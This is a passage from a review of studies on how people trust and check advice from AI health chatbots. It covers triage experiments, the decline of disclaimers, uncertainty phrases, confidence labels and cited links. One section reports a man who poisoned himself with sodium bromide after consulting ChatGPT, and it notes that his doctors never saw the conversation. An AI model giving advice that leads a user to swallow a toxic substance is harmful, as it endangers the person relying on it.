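Intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. Swain and colleagues cite two Dutch studies by Smak Gregoor and colleagues of a real skin-cancer app. In a small feasibility study, 54% of patients who had seen their doctor about a harmless mole that the app rated low-risk said the rating would have reassured them enough to cancel the visit. But in insurance records, people whose moles the app had rated low-risk had twice as many claims for harmless skin lesions. The app also increased the detection of cancers and their precursors by 32%, while claims for harmless lesions tripled or quadrupled.

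The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since people who check a mole with an app may already be more worried than most. But anyone who relied on the 54% would have expected fewer appointments. The insurance records cover actual visits but not users' trust in the app, so they can't show whether the people who saw a doctor were the ones who doubted it.

The Würzburg team's earlier experiment on labels also found a difference between attitudes and behaviour. An "AI" label made people less willing to follow advice, but not detectably less likely to save a link to the service. The best evidence on whether people check chatbots' answers is *The Decision to Verify*, which recorded real behaviour. It found that people who trusted chatbots more checked less, but its questions were about general knowledge.

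Surveys cover health but depend on memory. Yun and Bickmore's figures for following and cross-checking chatbot advice come from people's recollections of a whole year. Few studies observe behavior directly, partly because researchers more often evaluate a chatbot's text than study the people who read it. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 14 studies on chatbots that support communication with patients, and 11 of them assessed only what the chatbot wrote.

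People who trust AI health advice more may not be consistently more or less likely to seek care. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed 24 German adults while they used ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, to decide what to do about a case. People readily accepted advice that fitted their experience. When the advice contradicted them or listed too many possibilities, some decided to see a doctor quickly, without either following or dismissing the advice. One man had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. He still thought he could rule them out, but he was confused and chose more urgent care.

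A researcher who records only a person's final decision may wrongly conclude that they took a chatbot's warning seriously. People who trust a chatbot stay at home when it reassures them and go to hospital when it warns them, so researchers need to know what the advice was to tell whether trust leads to more or less care.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who acted on a conversation with ChatGPT and poisoned himself with sodium bromide, a chemical relative of table salt. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he was 60 and bought the bromide online.

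404 Media's *guy gives himself 19th century psychiatric illness after consulting with chatgpt* describes a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide on the basis of information from ChatGPT. He arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Once he had recovered enough to explain, he said he had read about the harms of salt and tried to stop eating it. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, while a healthy person has at most about 7. He spent three weeks in hospital.

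He relied on ChatGPT in the full sense, since he ordered a substance and ate it. It is much harder to say what this reveals about trust. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell how he had worded his question or whether the chatbot had recommended bromide as food. The advice may have been wrong, or he may have asked about chemical substitutes in general and misapplied a correct answer. Nobody measured his trust in ChatGPT, and he was already determined to give up salt before he asked.

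One case also can't show how common such harm is. Case reports don't include people who read the same answer and decide not to eat bromide, or people who decide against a dangerous diet because of a chatbot's advice. The doctors thought the patient had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both long since replaced.

### What people lose by ignoring good advice

Harm from following bad advice gets into medical journals more easily than harm from ignoring good advice, but the British trial contains plenty of the second kind. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Participants who copied down everything the chatbot suggested would have scored 69% instead of less than 34.5%, and would have beaten the control group easily. (Their lists would also have been mostly wrong, which the scoring ignored but a worried patient might not.)

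Kopka and colleagues measured this last step separately. In March 2024 they showed each of 600 German adults one of 27 cases, written by patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms and showed participants only the result, so no information could be lost in a conversation between participant and tool.

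| Right decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases for self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada helped, mainly by leading people to decide that they could treat some problems at home. It had solved 19 of the 27 cases, so people who always followed it would have been right about 70% of the time. Because people sometimes overruled it, their accuracy was roughly 6 percentage points lower than that. Most people (73%) kept their first decision regardless of Ada's advice.

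ChatGPT made people more cautious but no more accurate overall. Only 22 people in each group had an emergency case, so despite the large apparent improvement in emergencies, neither change is statistically significant. If the improvement is real, it could easily justify some unnecessary appointments.

Kopka and colleagues also report that, with Ada, 37% of people who were wrong at first accepted a correct recommendation, and 28% of those who were right at first gave up their answer for an incorrect one. With ChatGPT, the figures were 57% and 39%. They conclude that wrong advice misled people less often than right advice helped them. But these figures need correcting before anyone relies on them. The 37% is based on 170 people in the Ada group who were wrong at first, but the group's accuracy before the advice implies that only 141 were. The 57% is printed next to a count of 38 out of 52,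 which is 73%.

Chatbots can also help with tasks that involve no diagnosis. Simmich (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, had 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, look up practical information about the health system, such as which service takes applications for aged care. In late 2024 and early 2025, half used Microsoft Copilot, which combines an LLM with web search, and half used Google. Among Copilot users, 84% named the right aged care service, compared with 58% of Google users. Copilot users also found more of the eligibility rules for a travel allowance, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the other six tasks.

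The people who had used Google were more willing to adopt their tool than those who had used Copilot, even though the Copilot users had done slightly better. Participants didn't learn their scores, so the Copilot users couldn't have known this.

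## Warnings, confidence labels and sources

People can lose by ignoring good advice, so a remedy for overtrust has to do more than make them suspicious. Developers can warn users that AI makes mistakes, show how sure a model is of its answer, or link to sources. One test applies to each of these, which is how it changes the trust gap:

change in the trust gap = fall in trust in wrong answers − fall in trust in right answers

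Suppose people rate their trust in right answers at 4.2 out of 5 and in wrong ones at 3.9. A warning that lowers both ratings by 0.4 points leaves the gap at 0.3, but one that lowers trust in right answers by 0.1 and in wrong ones by 0.4 doubles the gap to 0.6.

A warning that lowers trust in all of a chatbot's answers may correct overtrust on average, but it doesn't help people work out which answers to doubt. If their trust was about right to begin with, the warning makes them trust the chatbot too little.

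### Warning cards

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults looked at five scripted chatbot conversations about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The replies came from GPT-5.2 and were the same for everyone. For 116 participants, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of LLMs and giving an example of a bad reply.

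The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Cards about risks specific to health lowered it more than cards about LLMs in general (an additional d = −0.26). Adding an explanation of how LLMs produce such errors had no clearly significant effect.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in deciding when to use LLMs for health information. Average confidence was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, not a significant difference. In written comments, many participants said they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

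The study can't show whether the cards improved calibration, because it did not vary the accuracy of the replies. Trust in right and wrong answers may have fallen equally. The trust score also covered more than accuracy. Two of its 11 items measured willingness to share personal details, such as a home address, with a chatbot, and people can become more careful with those details without changing their minds about its medical advice.

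The effect depended on how much people knew about AI, which the study measured with two quiz questions. Without the cards, those who knew least trusted LLMs most and were surest about when to use them. The published coefficients imply roughly these effects:

| Effect of the cards (points on a five-point scale) | Both quiz answers wrong | Both quiz answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs for health information | −0.7 | −0.1 |
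| Confidence in deciding when to use them | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a correction of misplaced trust. That is plausible, but it assumes that the better-informed people had the right level of trust, which nobody checked. Two questions are also a crude measure of knowledge, and these results come from exploratory tests, some of which could be significant by chance.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using an LLM and using ordinary web search for five kinds of task. The cards moved preferences away from LLMs for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition (−0.30). The shifts were smaller and not significant for lifestyle advice (−0.11) and emotional companionship (−0.07), and for companionship people preferred LLMs to search whether or not they saw the cards. The shift for therapeutic support was in between, at −0.25.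 The uncertainty ranges for the five tasks overlap, so the cards may have had about the same effect on several of them, rather than making people warier mainly where errors are most dangerous, which would make sense.

Some participants didn't believe the examples. One wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". If a warning exaggerates how often a product fails, users who notice may ignore it, and users who believe it may reject good advice.

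### Disclaimers in the answer

Chatbots' answers used to include warnings more often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it contained a statement that the model was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

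The 2022 disclaimer rate is less certain than the decline, because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also differed widely between companies in 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

Where the disclaimers appeared matters more for trust calibration than how many there were. GPT-3.5 Turbo put them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. A reader who took a missing disclaimer as a good sign would have been least wary of advice about drug interactions.

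Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and found that the more accurate models included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They worry that users will overestimate these models. Frequent disclaimers were a rough sign of a less reliable model, but someone who uses only one chatbot can't compare how often different models include them.

Chatbots still sent people to doctors after disclaimers became less common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025, using questions that real patients had posted online. Of these answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional in at least some circumstances. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately not counted such advice as a disclaimer. This difference in definitions can reverse the verdict on a model. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers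 by their definition, but it explicitly recommended a doctor in 89% of its answers in Reis's later study.

A recommendation that appears in nearly every answer doesn't help patients tell which answers are wrong. Even patients with minor complaints usually got it, although two raters had judged that online advice would initially be enough for them. Urgent wording was more informative, since only 15 of the 213 answers that told the patient to seek help urgently were about minor complaints. It helps patients judge how serious their symptoms may be, but not how likely the rest of the answer is to be wrong.

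Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, so current rates may differ. Where a warning appears also matters. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported in February 2026 that Google's AI summaries showed no warning when people first saw medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner, which carried the same story, the warning appeared only after users clicked "Show more", below the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type.

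It is unclear how much removing disclaimers harms users. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT told Gregory that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust and make people engage more critically. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers had little effect on how people viewed AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. Denecke and Gabarron found little sign that disclaimers made readers want a second opinion, though their test was weak.

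### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

An expression of doubt, unlike a general warning, can appear on only some answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such expressions with 404 Americans, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine, which were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four.

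One group saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. In two other groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could look things up online.

| | Plain answers | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
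| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were more accurate, less likely to agree with it, less confident in its answers and less willing to depend on it than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had no significant effect on any of these. Neither kind changed how trustworthy people believed the AI was, so measuring only that belief would have missed the effects of first-person doubt.

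The group without the AI did best because the AI was wrong half the time. On questions the AI got right, people given its plain answers scored 88.5% and people without it scored 77.9%. On questions it got wrong, they scored 33.0% and 64.7% respectively. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and these rates had stayed the same, people with it would have scored about 83% and people without it about 77%.

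The next table compares trust in right and wrong answers with and without doubt. Here, a person accepts an answer if their own final answer is the same.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
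| "It's not clear" group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| "It's not clear" group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Within the "I'm not sure" group, doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 percentage points and of right answers by 3. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, stayed at 1.3. Doubt made them stricter about accepting any answer, and acceptance fell more for wrong answers because they were already accepting nearly all the right ones. Doubt could hardly have helped them spot errors, because Kim and colleagues had assigned it at random and it contained no information about which answers were wrong.

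The "I'm not sure" group accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers expressed no doubt (56.4%, compared with 67.0% in the group with plain answers). Occasional doubt may have reminded people to check everything. However, this comparison is exploratory, and each group had only about 100 people. The d′ values also reflect both what people found online and how they judged the text.

Of the 186 participants who saw the AI express doubt, 102 thought it had been unable to answer, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the doubt was meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human. If many users came to see such doubt as a routine legal disclaimer, it would probably lose its effect.

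### Doubt about parts of an answer

An answer can be right about a disease and wrong about the dose, so a single expression of doubt for the whole answer may be too coarse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested finer signals of uncertainty with 192 Americans, nearly all of whom had a degree. The task was much like Kim and colleagues', with eight medical questions and an AI that answered four correctly.

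A control group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a bar with an uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. A fourth saw red shading on the words the model had generated with the least certainty.

| | No signal | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
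| Right answers accepted | 82.0% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 88.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47.2% | 56.3% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Confidence in right AI answers (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.91 | 3.72 | 4.14 |
| Confidence in wrong AI answers (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.09 | 3.15 | 3.18 |

None of the signals helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. The gap in confidence between the two was widest with no signal (1.40 points) and narrowest with the diagram (0.57). Villavicencio and colleagues report that the signals did not significantly change this gap, which is surprising because their published uncertainty ranges are narrow. Even if the narrowing of the gap is due to chance, there is no sign of improvement.

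Shading single words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This is possibly because most words are easy to predict and stay unshaded, so a wrong answer can look mostly safe. A model's uncertainty about a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The model may assign similar probabilities to "doctor" and "physician", a choice that makes no difference to the patient, but a high probability to a wrong dose. Ahmed and colleagues' bold type had no effect on average trust.

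People who saw the diagram checked less than the control group. They clicked about 0.32 links per question, compared with 0.56 in the control group, and made about 0.25 web searches, compared with 0.34. (The paper presents these figures as shares of questions, but one of its ranges for link clicks goes above 100%, so they are probably counts.) People with the diagram also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people used the scores as a substitute for checking.

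The remaining checking was better targeted, because people with the diagram searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The control group did not clearly do this. But the better targeting did not improve final answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling highly confident got only half the questions right.

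### A confidence label has to follow the errors

These signals could help people find errors only if they showed more uncertainty when the model was more likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues designed their experiment so that expressed uncertainty did not track errors, and the labels that Warren and colleagues tested didn't track them either. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own confidence estimates, but did not select them for quality, and note that such estimates are often overconfident.

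Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and labels each one "high confidence" or "low confidence". A label is correct if it says "high" on a right answer or "low" on a wrong one. The table compares labels that are correct for 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers with labels that are correct for 90% of each.

| | Label correct 60% of the time | Label correct 90% of the time |
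|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled "high" | 580 | 820 |
| Share of these that are right | 93% | 99% |
| Answers labelled "low" | 420 | 180 |
| Share of these that are right | 86% | 50% |
| Right answers labelled "low" | 360 | 90 |
| Wrong answers labelled "low" | 60 | 90 |

With the weaker label, an answer marked "low confidence" is still right 86% of the time. Someone who rejects all such answers rejects about six right answers for every error they avoid, compared with about one with the better label. If they check the answers instead, they find an error in about one in seven with the weaker label and one in two with the better one.

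A label's overall accuracy can be misleading. If a chatbot got 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and marked every answer "high confidence", the label would be correct 90% of the time but would not flag any of the 100 errors. Developers therefore need to measure the label's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

Even with the better label, a user who rejects everything marked "low" makes 900 good decisions out of 1,000, the same as one who accepts every answer. The label helps if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as it often is in medicine, or if the user can check the answers.

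People are more likely to rely on an answer that sounds certain, so confident wording on wrong answers can do a lot of harm. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which was not about health, 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

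Numerical confidence labels can also make people too sure of their answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment, also outside health, in which people answered questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer. When they saw only the answer, their confidence rose by 11 percentage points and their accuracy by 6. When they also saw the LLM's stated confidence, their own confidence rose by 16 points but their accuracy by only 7.5.

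Signals help more when they are informative. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They repeated this with 81 more people, using explanations that an LLM had rewritten to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure throughout. People again did better than with ordinary explanations, so the benefit doesn't depend on one stock phrase at the start. But the questions came from general exams, and no comparable experiment has tested wording that matches the model's confidence when it gives medical advice.

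### Links that people don't open

A link lets readers check an answer, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Without opening the link, readers may assume that the answer is based on the source, or that a company would not cite a page that contradicts its own product. They may also find the answer more credible if the source has a familiar name, such as that of a hospital.

Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and asked people what they had based each answer on. Depending on the group, people opened at least one link for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers, but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. So for at least 29% of the answers, they claimed to have used the sources without opening any. Some may have misremembered or exaggerated. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

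A source title that agrees with a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The chatbot may have copied a mistake from that page, or the page may contain a condition that the title leaves out, such as an age limit for a medicine.

AI answers with links also replaced other kinds of checking. People reported doing their own internet search for about 19% of questions when they had plain AI answers and for 93% when they had no AI. In the "I'm not sure" group, people searched for 34% of questions when the answer expressed doubt and 23% when it didn't, but they didn't click links more often. People who doubted the AI apparently preferred to look elsewhere, which is sensible if the AI chose the links.

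None of these groups saw the same AI answers without links, so the experiment can't show how much the links raised trust. The source icons that Warren and colleagues tested did not significantly raise trust compared with no indicator. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gave some people web search results alongside an LLM's answers. These people were more confident in their accuracy ratings of genuine content than people without search results, but confidence in a rating doesn't measure trust in the answer.

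Opening a link helps only if the page is reliable and the reader can find the error. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A reader who checks a misleading answer against a clinic's sales page might find that the page supports it.

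Good sources don't guarantee a good answer. When the Guardian criticised some of Google's AI health summaries, Google replied that they linked to "well-known, reputable sources", according to Search Engine Journal. Both could be right, because a summary can misread a reputable page or leave out the sentence that matters to a particular patient.

### The right advice that people reject

In most of these experiments, half of the AI's answers were wrong. When a chatbot is wrong less often, caution leads people to reject more right answers for each wrong one they avoid. The next table applies the experiments' acceptance rates to a chatbot that gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. For expressions of doubt, it compares answers with and without doubt in the same group, and for the other signals, it compares each group with the group that saw no signal.

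| Change per 1,000 answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" (Kim and colleagues) | −27 | −8 |
| "It's not clear" (Kim and colleagues) | −105 | −15 |
| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −47 | +9 |
| Scores for reasoning steps (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −4 | +3 |
| Shading on single words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | +55 | +11 |

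The phrase "I'm not sure" leads people to reject about three right answers for each error they avoid, and "It's not clear" leads them to reject about seven. These phrases are worth using only where accepting an error does several times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Shading leads people to accept more answers of both kinds, with five more right answers accepted for each extra error.

The numbers are rough because most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and because people might be less suspicious of a chatbot that was usually right. The table leaves out warning cards because Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted answers. Their participants might have rejected a lot of good advice or none.

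People who doubt an answer can also check it instead of rejecting it. In the "It's not clear" group, people spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions where the AI expressed doubt and 1.84 minutes on the others. If they spend those 23 extra seconds on a useful check, such as reading the leaflet that comes with a medicine, they can catch an error without giving up right answers. A warning next to the dose could mention the leaflet, which "AI can make mistakes" doesn't do.
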